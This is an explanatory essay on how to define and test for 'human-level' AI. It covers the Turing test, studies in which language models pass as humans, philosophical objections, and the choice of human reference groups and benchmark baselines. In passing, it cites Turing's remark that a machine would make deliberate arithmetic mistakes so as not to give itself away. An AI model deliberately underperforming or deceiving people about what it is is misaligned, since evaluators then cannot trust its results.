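# How to set a threshold for calling an AI system human-level intelligent

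## What "human-level" claims, and what a threshold must specify

An AI system has human-level intelligence if its ability is comparable to that of people across a broad range of mental tasks. The most common name for a broadly capable AI system is artificial general intelligence (AGI). On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. The same day, ARC Prize, the foundation behind a much-cited test, published a near-perfect score for OpenAI's new model under one of the foundation's two test set-ups, but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

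Neither side in this exchange disputed the score, but they lacked a common threshold, a stated rule for which test results earn the label. More results will not supply one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families, including one based on psychological test batteries and one based on how efficiently a system learns. Under economic definitions it remained undecided, because data on whether the systems replace workers was lacking. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the verdict on the same systems did vary with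 the definition.

### Capability, level and generality

Functional capability is what a system can do, judged by its behaviour, regardless of its inner workings or whether it has experiences. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of what would follow from machines more intelligent than people, Chalmers (2010) stipulates that intelligence means only functional capability, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. Most claims about human-level intelligence are about functional capability, but philosophers have disagreed over whether behaviour is enough for intelligence since Alan Turing proposed his conversation test in 1950.

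AGI is often, but not always, a synonym for human-level intelligence. OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits that into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that needed a million practice runs for each new job could satisfy the Charter but would fail ARC Prize's definition. The opposite would be true of a system that learned as fast as a person but did no economically valuable work.

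Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In everyday use, "human level" covers the whole range between "AI" and "AI+", which is the upper half of human ability. The scale also assumes that a single measure can rank any two systems, which Chalmers grants only for simplicity. Others reject this assumption. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities, some of which are in tension with each other.

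How well a system performs and how many things it can do are separate matters. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. This sounds odd only to people who take "general" to imply high performance. He thinks many people now do, and that they use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence.

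If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, a machine qualifies only when its weakest skill reaches the human mark. Because skills improve at different rates, its other skills will have passed that mark long before. AI Impacts (2014), a research group's reference page on the concept, therefore warns that the first "human-level" system will be much better than a human at many things, and that the effects people expect from such a system may arrive before it technically qualifies.

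### Where the names came from

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about arms races. He discussed it alongside self-replicating molecular factories and argued that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each side would fear starting its build-up late. His argument required machines that could run production without people, but they didn't have to closely match the human mind.

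The term "AGI" spread after Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg reintroduced it around 2002. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers at the time were frustrated that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. "AGI" was a way of recalling the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years, remembers it as a pejorative that separated colleagues with serious aims from everyone else. Mitchell adds that once it was clear robots would go on struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

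By 2026 people were using the term AGI very loosely. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that AGI had already been achieved, while recent research papers held that it had not. The physicist who invented the term agreed with Huang, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* contrasted OpenAI's claim with a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before Brockman's briefing.

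The meaning of "AI" on its own has also shifted, in the opposite direction. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He called this human-level system simply "AI". Today's legal definitions set a far lower threshold. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in the definition it revised in 2023, and the European Union, in its AI Act of 2024, describe an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Neither definition compares the system with a person. The EU's version excludes software that only executes rules people wrote, but it includes a spam filter that has learned from examples. A system can therefore easily meet the legal definition of AI while being far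 from human-level. A reader who applied that definition to Chalmers's forecast would wrongly conclude that he was unsure whether software as common as a spam filter would exist by 2100.

### What a threshold must settle

A threshold that other people can apply has to fix seven things:

- Behaviour or mechanism. Either the results suffice, or the system must also reach them in a certain way, for instance by reasoning and not by recall.
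- The reference group, meaning the people whose performance counts as the human level. They may be average adults, skilled adults or experts, and their measured performance on the same tasks is the human baseline.
- The tasks and the coverage, which is the share of those tasks on which the system must reach the required level. AI Impacts points out that full coverage can be absurdly strict. If a few customers will always prefer a human waiter, a demand that machines compete in every economically useful skill keeps the label out of reach for a reason that makes no difference to anything.
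- The aggregation rule, the formula that turns many results into one score or verdict, such as an average or a minimum. It matters most for an uneven profile, with results far above the human level on some abilities and far below it on others. The literature calls such profiles "jagged".
- The test conditions: time, money, outside help, and the harness, which is the software around a model during a test that supplies its tools, its memory and the form of its inputs.
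- The height. A system may have to equal the reference group (human parity), beat it, or merely come close. AI Impacts asks about a machine that replaces every hairdresser with slightly worse and much cheaper haircuts. If that does not count, machines could take over all human work without ever being "human-level"; if it does, someone has to state how much worse is still acceptable.
- The judge: who chooses the rule, who runs the tests, and who may revise the rule later. Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported.

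Aguilera Briones argues that the last item belongs with the rest, although it looks procedural and technical papers tend to skip it. A criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard when it comes from a company that profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make the criterion false. The same applies to a safety standard drafted by the firm it regulates.

A typical one-line definition is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". Aguilera Briones finds at least three unstated parameters in it: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. By the list above, it leaves five fully open. It does specify that behaviour is what matters, because it refers only to being better at tasks, and it partly specifies the height, because "better" rules out parity but gives no margin.

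"The average human" could be the median adult alive today, the median adult with a secondary education, or the mean score of whoever answered a recruitment advertisement, and these baselines would differ widely on an English reading test. "Cognitive tasks" might include filing a tax return, learning a new board game, and noticing that a friend is upset. A system that beats the chosen people on 95 of 100 tasks and fails badly on the other five is better on average but not on every task, and the sentence doesn't specify which is required. It also doesn't specify whether the people may use a search engine, whether the machine may spend a thousand dollars per answer, or who makes the final judgment.

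Longer definitions specify more but still leave gaps. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels of AI, from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". They said explicitly that the levels grade what systems do, not how they do it. As Scientific American noted, their paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Its lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called the choice of tasks an active area of research.

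### Why the purpose comes first

The right answer to each of the seven choices depends on what the threshold will be used for. Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's article, and ability has no natural break there for a test to find. AI Impacts illustrates the dependence on use with cost. Someone who worries about a machine acquiring resources by illicit means should ask when any system can match a person at any price. An economist who studies wages needs to know when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, and the gap between the two dates is hard to estimate.

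A threshold produces a false positive when it gives the label to a system that lacks the ability the user cares about, and a false negative when it withholds the label from a system that has that ability. Making the threshold stricter usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the relative harm of the two errors should decide how strict to be.

Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the system has the ability. Let F be the loss from a false positive and M the loss from a false negative. Awarding the label has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and withholding it has an expected loss of pM. Awarding is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). This threshold is 10% if a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, and 90% if a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative. Two people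 with the same evidence and the same beliefs about a system can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken, because they weigh the two errors differently.

In a scientific description, both errors do little harm. A researcher can publish the whole profile of results without the label and still give colleagues all the information they need.

A forecast of "human-level AI" is close to uninterpretable unless it states its threshold. Forecasts require a yes or no at some date, and the answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

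A regulator who fears dangerous systems has reason to set a low threshold and tolerate some false alarms, because missing one is usually the worse error. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the consequences of the label. The EU can use a very low threshold for "AI" because the label alone brings few duties, and the heavier ones depend mostly on how the system is used. A law that attached heavy duties to the word "AGI" would need far more care, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions in use.

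Contracts leave the least room for error, because a false positive gives money or rights to one party at the other's expense, and each party has a reason to prefer the error that favours it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once made AGI a contractual trigger. When a reporter asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces his words from The New Stack. Siegler called it marketing. A company that uses the term in that way loses little from a false positive, so there is good reason to ask for the seven choices before treating such an announcement as a finding.

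## Deciding whether behaviour alone is enough

The best-known behavioural threshold comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. To answer the original question, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

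The game starts with a man, a woman and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator sends typed questions to the other two and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before, so the error rate with the original pair is the human baseline. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

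Turing's test uses typed text, so a machine isn't penalised for lacking a human body or voice. The questions can cover almost any subject, and Turing's samples include a sonnet, a chess problem and an addition. The machine's answer to the addition is wrong by 100, which fits his later remark that a machine doing well in the test would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

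Turing meant passing his test to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. He granted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but it doesn't apply to a machine that passes. He was less impressed by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not call a machine the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks. He said that people rely instead on a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and that examiners already use live questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote.

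Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that this prediction was separate from the test itself, although people often treat the 70% figure as the pass mark. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does much better than guessing. The same paper describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players facing a model recognised it 60% of the time, which is below Turing's 70% but still better than chance.

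### Language models in the Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen published the peer-reviewed account of an experiment they had first reported in 2025. In each game, an interrogator held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, and after at most five minutes had to pick the human. If interrogators guessed at random, they would pick the AI system half the time. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

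Some models received only a basic prompt with the rules, some recent news, and instructions that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and returns stock phrases.

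| System | Prompt | Time limit | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 5 min | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 5 min | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 5 min | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 5 min | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 5 min | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 5 min | 21% |
| GPT-5 | persona | 15 min | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 15 min | 56% |
| ELIZA | none | 15 min | 17% |

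ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators weren't choosing at random. If they had been, every system would have scored about 50% and "passed". But they usually spotted ELIZA, which showed that they weren't. Some of those who thought ELIZA was human said it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

The experiment showed that a language model with suitable instructions can pass as a human stranger to a layperson in a short typed conversation. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, because GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, yet its score fell by half without the persona. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions of some kind and training could build the persona in. That is a fair defence of the pass, but a measure of general ability should not depend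 so heavily on instructions about style, such as whether to use slang.

The interrogators' methods support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable reasons for picking the human was that the human didn't know something. Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than the real person beside it. But interrogators cited style more often than any other reason, so a machine could win largely on style. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

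Other researchers repeated the test in new settings in 2026, with mixed results. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran it in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse because it would have seen less Finnish in training. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own role prompt from the description given to the human players. Of 36 judges, 17 were right at the end, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, but that criterion is easier to meet with a small sample. The reported figures are also compatible with judges being right about two times in three.

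Segersven and Henttonen found that judges who relied on colloquial language did worse than chance because they took slang as a sign of a human author. They see the test as measuring whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world. They think this takes more competence than critics who dismiss it as surface mimicry recognise. What a system needs to pass also varies between social worlds. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

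Machines did worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a group version of the Turing test in which 17 people and 19 language models each served as both judge and respondent. The models still sometimes passed for people.

### Block's look-up machine

Better judges and longer conversations would fix some of these weaknesses. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no improvement of this kind would be enough. He began by making the behavioural view as strong as he could. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he removed them and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. His argument then runs as follows:

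1. There is only a finite number of different conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large enough team could, in principle, write out every one of them in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could store this list. After each remark it would find a stored conversation that begins the same way and print the next line, so it would always reply sensibly.
4. The machine would have no intelligence of its own, because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance.
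5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build his machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because his claim is about what intelligence is. He roughly estimates that the machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

That works against a definition, but a threshold is a rule for judging systems that exist, and no real machine can store the huge number of answers needed for a long, varied and unpredictable examination. A system that passes one must be producing its answers in some other way, which supports judging by behaviour. Block partly answers this by arguing that people get bored and misread things, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a smaller store with tricks like ELIZA's. This is plausible for five minutes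 of small talk but much less so for a week of unfamiliar problems.

Functionalists accept Block's conclusion but deny that it counts against their view. They define a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads the system to do. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block reports their complaint that behaviourism is too liberal because it attributes minds to things that have none. The look-up machine is an example. When a person learns that a shop has closed, the belief affects many later remarks and plans. A stored line in Block's machine affects only one point in one conversation, so nothing in the machine plays the role of a belief.

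A system could have the right causal roles without having a human brain. Block imagines Martians who trade with people and write for human journals, but turn out to have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour. He says a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it.

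### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a more sweeping argument in 1980:

1. A computer running a program handles symbols by formal rules, which refer to the symbols' shapes and not to their meanings.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could sit in a room and follow the same rules by hand, passing out replies that a Chinese reader would take for a native speaker's.
3. This person would not understand Chinese.
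4. The person has everything that a computer has simply by running the program.
5. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Block's argument rules out only one kind of program, while Searle's rules out every program, however ingenious its rulebook. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument has no reason to inspect how a program works, because no finding could make the program qualify as intelligent.

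Functionalists usually answer that the person in the room is only a component, like the processor in a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rulebook and notes, so the person's failure to understand doesn't show that the system fails to. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Functionalists respond that the person's head would now hold two sets of states. One produces the answers in Chinese, and the other produces the person's honest denial, in English, of knowing any Chinese. The denial is therefore evidence only about the second set. People's intuitions differ here, and experiments are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

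A threshold for functional capability can be set without deciding whether the system understands. Searle assumes that the Chinese room gives excellent replies, so his conclusion that it lacks understanding does not change what the system can do. His conclusion does matter to people who use "human-level intelligence" to mean understanding in his sense. If he is right, they should ignore all test scores from digital computers, even perfect ones.

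### The objection from known mechanism

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued from behavioural evidence that current language models already have human-level intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that they had treated people and models as two comparable black boxes. He argues that we got the concept of intelligence from humans, and that we have no rival explanation of human behaviour because nobody fully understands the mechanism of human intelligence. Engineers built language models, however, and know their operating principle, which is statistical optimisation for predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Vannacci thinks this principle explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, so establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for.

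Functionalists reply that an explanation at one level doesn't invalidate an explanation at another. If neuroscientists could derive everything a person says from the firing of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Turing noticed the reaction behind the objection in 1950. When people learn how a machine does something, they find the method "really rather base", whatever it is.

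Vannacci's argument has two further problems. First, "next-token prediction" describes what training rewards, not which procedures the model learned in order to predict well, and he accepts that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace. Second, his condition looks impossible to meet. Everything a machine does follows from its mechanism, so a machine whose builders understood it completely could never qualify, yet he says that AGI is possible in principle.

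A narrower version of the objection still holds. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so a good answer may echo one that a person wrote. In Block's example, a man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so his results are no evidence of his own skill. This is a good reason for testers to use questions whose answers could not have been in the training data, but it doesn't justify rejecting behavioural evidence altogether.

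### Between behaviour and mechanism

One intermediate option is to demand more behaviour. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed this in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), where he called Turing's version a "pen-pal" test because it covers only language. His Total Turing Test adds everything that people can do with their bodies in the physical world. In later papers he set out a scale:

- T2: the system is indistinguishable from a person in written exchange.
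- T3: it is a robot that is also indistinguishable in how it perceives and acts.
- T4: its internal workings match those of a brain as well.
- T5: it matches a person in every physical respect.

Harnad thinks T3 escapes Searle's argument. A robot's camera and arm do more than manipulate symbols, so a person with a rulebook could not duplicate everything the robot does. The robot can also connect the word "apple" to apples by picking them out. Even so, *Other Bodies, Other Minds* concedes that no test of this kind can guarantee that a body has a mind.

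Moving up the scale to T3 brings back the physical tasks that most definitions of AGI have dropped. T3 also can't be a necessary condition of intelligence, because a paralysed person who thinks perfectly well would fail it. T4 measures resemblance to human beings, so it would exclude Block's Martians, and a system could fail it without lacking any ability.

The other option is to examine how a system reasons. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* reports a three-step method that the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni, a professor of predictive analytics, proposed in 2023. First, they would give a program problems from psychology experiments, such as whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that Ann is intelligent or rich, or both. Logically it does, but most people reject the inference because nothing suggested that Ann might be rich. A program that also rejects it moves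 to the second step, where it must explain its reasoning as a person might. In the third, the examiners search its source code for parts that perform the same functions as human reasoning, such as one system for quick inferences and another for slow deliberation.

The first step would fail a program for getting the logic right, so the proposal tests for human-style reasoning more than for good reasoning. Melanie Mitchell thinks this is useful in some settings. She told Communications of the ACM that a machine that drives among people needs to understand the world as they do, whereas one that looks for discoveries in masses of data may do better with its own abstractions. The second step asks for explanations, which are more behaviour, and Huma Shah of Coventry University, who has run Turing tests, said that the Turing test already allows such questions. A model trained on human explanations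 can produce a plausible one whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. The third step suits programs that people wrote line by line. In a language model, the relevant procedures are spread over billions of learned numbers, so reading the source code reveals little about them.

### The practical choice

Outsiders can apply a behavioural threshold without access to a company's code, and they can repeat the test if they doubt the result. To rule out memorised answers, the tasks have to be new, and too many and too varied for any store of prepared replies to cover. This requires a much longer and broader test than five minutes of small talk.

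A mechanistic threshold needs an agreed theory of which processes amount to intelligence, and there isn't one. Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but wishes he could say more about what that is. Without a theory, people tend to argue about process by pointing to behaviour. François Chollet, then at Google, told Communications of the ACM that language models relied entirely on memorisation, and pointed to his ARC puzzles, on which the best AI systems scored about 30% and people 80%. ARC Prize has since verified scores of about 98% on the first version of those puzzles. Either the newer models do more than memorise, or their builders found a way to use memorisation to solve puzzles designed to prevent it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

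For most purposes, it is better to set a broad behavioural threshold and forbid a few methods, such as stored answers and hidden human help. This accommodates the sound part of Block's argument without requiring a theory of intelligence. Inspecting how a system works is still worthwhile when people will rely on the system in situations that no test covered, because one that has learned a general method is more likely to cope there than one that has learned many individual cases.

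## Choosing the people to compare the system with

Judging whether a test score shows human-level intelligence requires comparing it with people's scores. Those scores vary, so choosing a different reference group can reverse the verdict even if the system's score stays the same. Researchers often state the comparison as a percentile, the percentage of the reference group that the system outperforms. A system at the 50th percentile matches the group's median member.

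The comparison groups in use, from least to most capable, are any competent adult, the median adult, educated adults, skilled adults, leading professionals, the best individual, and all humans together.

### Ordinary adults

A system meets the lowest standard if it does as well as a competent adult with no particular skill in the task. People who test for dangerous abilities use such a standard to rule those abilities out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, includes a made-up sample report on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The novices, who are science undergraduates, score 60%. A model that scores below 60% lacks expert skill, because it can't match the novices, while a model that scores above 60% needs further testing. Doing as well as novices is only weak evidence that a system has expert skill,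 though doing worse than them is strong evidence that it doesn't.

"Human-level" most naturally suggests a comparison with the median adult, and Chalmers's definition of "AI" refers to the average human. This standard can be odd if taken literally. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company unveiling a system that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explaining that the system is human-level because most people can't do those things either.

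"The median adult" also depends on which population is measured. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They would instead compare systems with the whole world's population.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They want to sample widely, but they also want to know how a system would cope with real situations, many of which call for knowledge that people acquire in adulthood and through schooling.

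### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes six levels that compare AI systems with skilled adults. It rates a system's performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, separately from its generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
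|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | people doing tasks through an online platform |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
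| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system earns the level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks, although it may do better on some.

"Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people who have the skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. For rare skills, this standard is much higher than it looks. Let s be the share of all adults who have a skill, and q the share of those skilled adults whom the system outperforms. If everyone without the skill does worse than the system, it outperforms 1 − s(1 − q) of all adults. A system at the median of the skilled group then outperforms 95% of all adults when one in ten has the skill, and 99.5% when one in a hundred does.

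The comparison group changes with the task, so the human standard is a composite. No single person is a median lawyer, a median chemist and a median Turkish translator. Someone also has to decide how skilled people must be to count as part of each group. The median bookkeeper will be more skilled if the group contains only qualified accountants than if it contains everyone who has kept accounts for a club.

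The scale clarifies some disagreements about AGI, because people on opposite sides may just have different levels in mind. Morris and colleagues place the claim that language models were already AGI in 2023 at "Emerging", most older definitions of AGI at "Competent", and the definition in OpenAI's Charter at "Exceptional".

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Level 1 overall, and the current version of the paper keeps that placement. Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework, which Morris and her co-author Shane Legg also worked on, shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. Neither paper assigns a level to any model released after September 2023, so anyone who calls a 2026 model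 "Level 2" or "Level 3" is making their own judgment.

The newer framework also changes the reference group from skilled adults to educated ones. This greatly lowers the threshold on specialist tasks, because most people who finished school can't draft a contract or read an X-ray. The change makes more sense for the basic abilities that Burnell and colleagues want to measure, such as attention and memory, where there is no obvious group of skilled people.

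### Leading professionals and the best individual

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about AI, uses a far more demanding comparison group. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

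The Institute's definition uses the same percentile as Morris and colleagues' "Expert" level. A system can miss some tasks and still be "Expert", but it fails the Institute's definition if it falls short in even one occupation. This requirement suits a question about replacing workers, because an employer would compare the system with good people in that job. The definition also uses human performance as of 2025, so that the standard doesn't keep rising as professionals use AI to do better work.

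The median expert in the survey, which ran in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The corresponding median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, is 2047. We can infer little from these dates about when a system will match the median adult, which could happen decades earlier. Even this careful definition is inconsistent about the reference group. A footnote on the same page describes the standard as "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is well above the 90th percentile.

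The best individual is the natural comparison for testing whether a machine can do what no person can. Morris and colleagues use this comparison for their "Superhuman" level, where they place AlphaFold because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists.

Outside such clear cases, nobody knows who the best individual is, so researchers use the best person they tested. How good that person is depends on how many people they tested. On average, the best of n people drawn at random from a group outperforms a fraction n/(n + 1) of that group, which is 67% for two people, 91% for ten and 99% for a hundred. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, at least two experts try each task, and the best attempt is the expert baseline. If only two tried, and they were typical of their field, the baseline is closer to a good expert than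 to the best one. Burnell and colleagues considered using the best score in their sample and noted that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the panel of all solvers

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on members of the public in San Diego and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts.

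The average test-taker scored 60%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives three other figures from the same testing programme. The 407 participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including those from puzzles that ARC Prize later discarded. For the finished collection, the figure was 66% of attempted grids, or 75% with the results aggregated by puzzle.

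In May 2025, the best AI systems in their table scored 3%, but machine scores have since risen far above that. A system that scores 73% beats the average person if that average is 60%, 62% or 66%, but not if it is 75%. A system that scores 95% beats all four averages. The 75% is probably higher because the finished collection includes a large training set with many puzzles that most people found easy. The 60% is a fairer comparison for a system that faces only the harder evaluation puzzles, and both systems score well above it.

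Both systems fail against the panel of all test-takers, because at least two people solved every puzzle. ARC Prize sums this up as "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". But the 100% was bound to happen, since ARC Prize had removed every puzzle that fell short. Pooling also makes any group look much stronger than its members. If each of n people independently has a probability p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is

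1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1).

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will solve it 99.6% of the time, although none of them would be likely to score near 100% alone. Even a puzzle that only one person in five can solve has a 56% chance of being solved by at least two of the nine.

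We can't tell from this study whether the 95% system would beat the best individual, because no participant took the whole test that a machine takes. Each participant attempted about 33 test grids, drawn at random from a pool of more than 1,800.

The panel is the right comparison for ARC Prize's purpose, which is to find things that people can learn and machines can't. If a machine fails 5% of the puzzles, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle it failed. The panel is far too strict for testing whether a machine can do as well as a typical person, and a score of 73% is enough for that.

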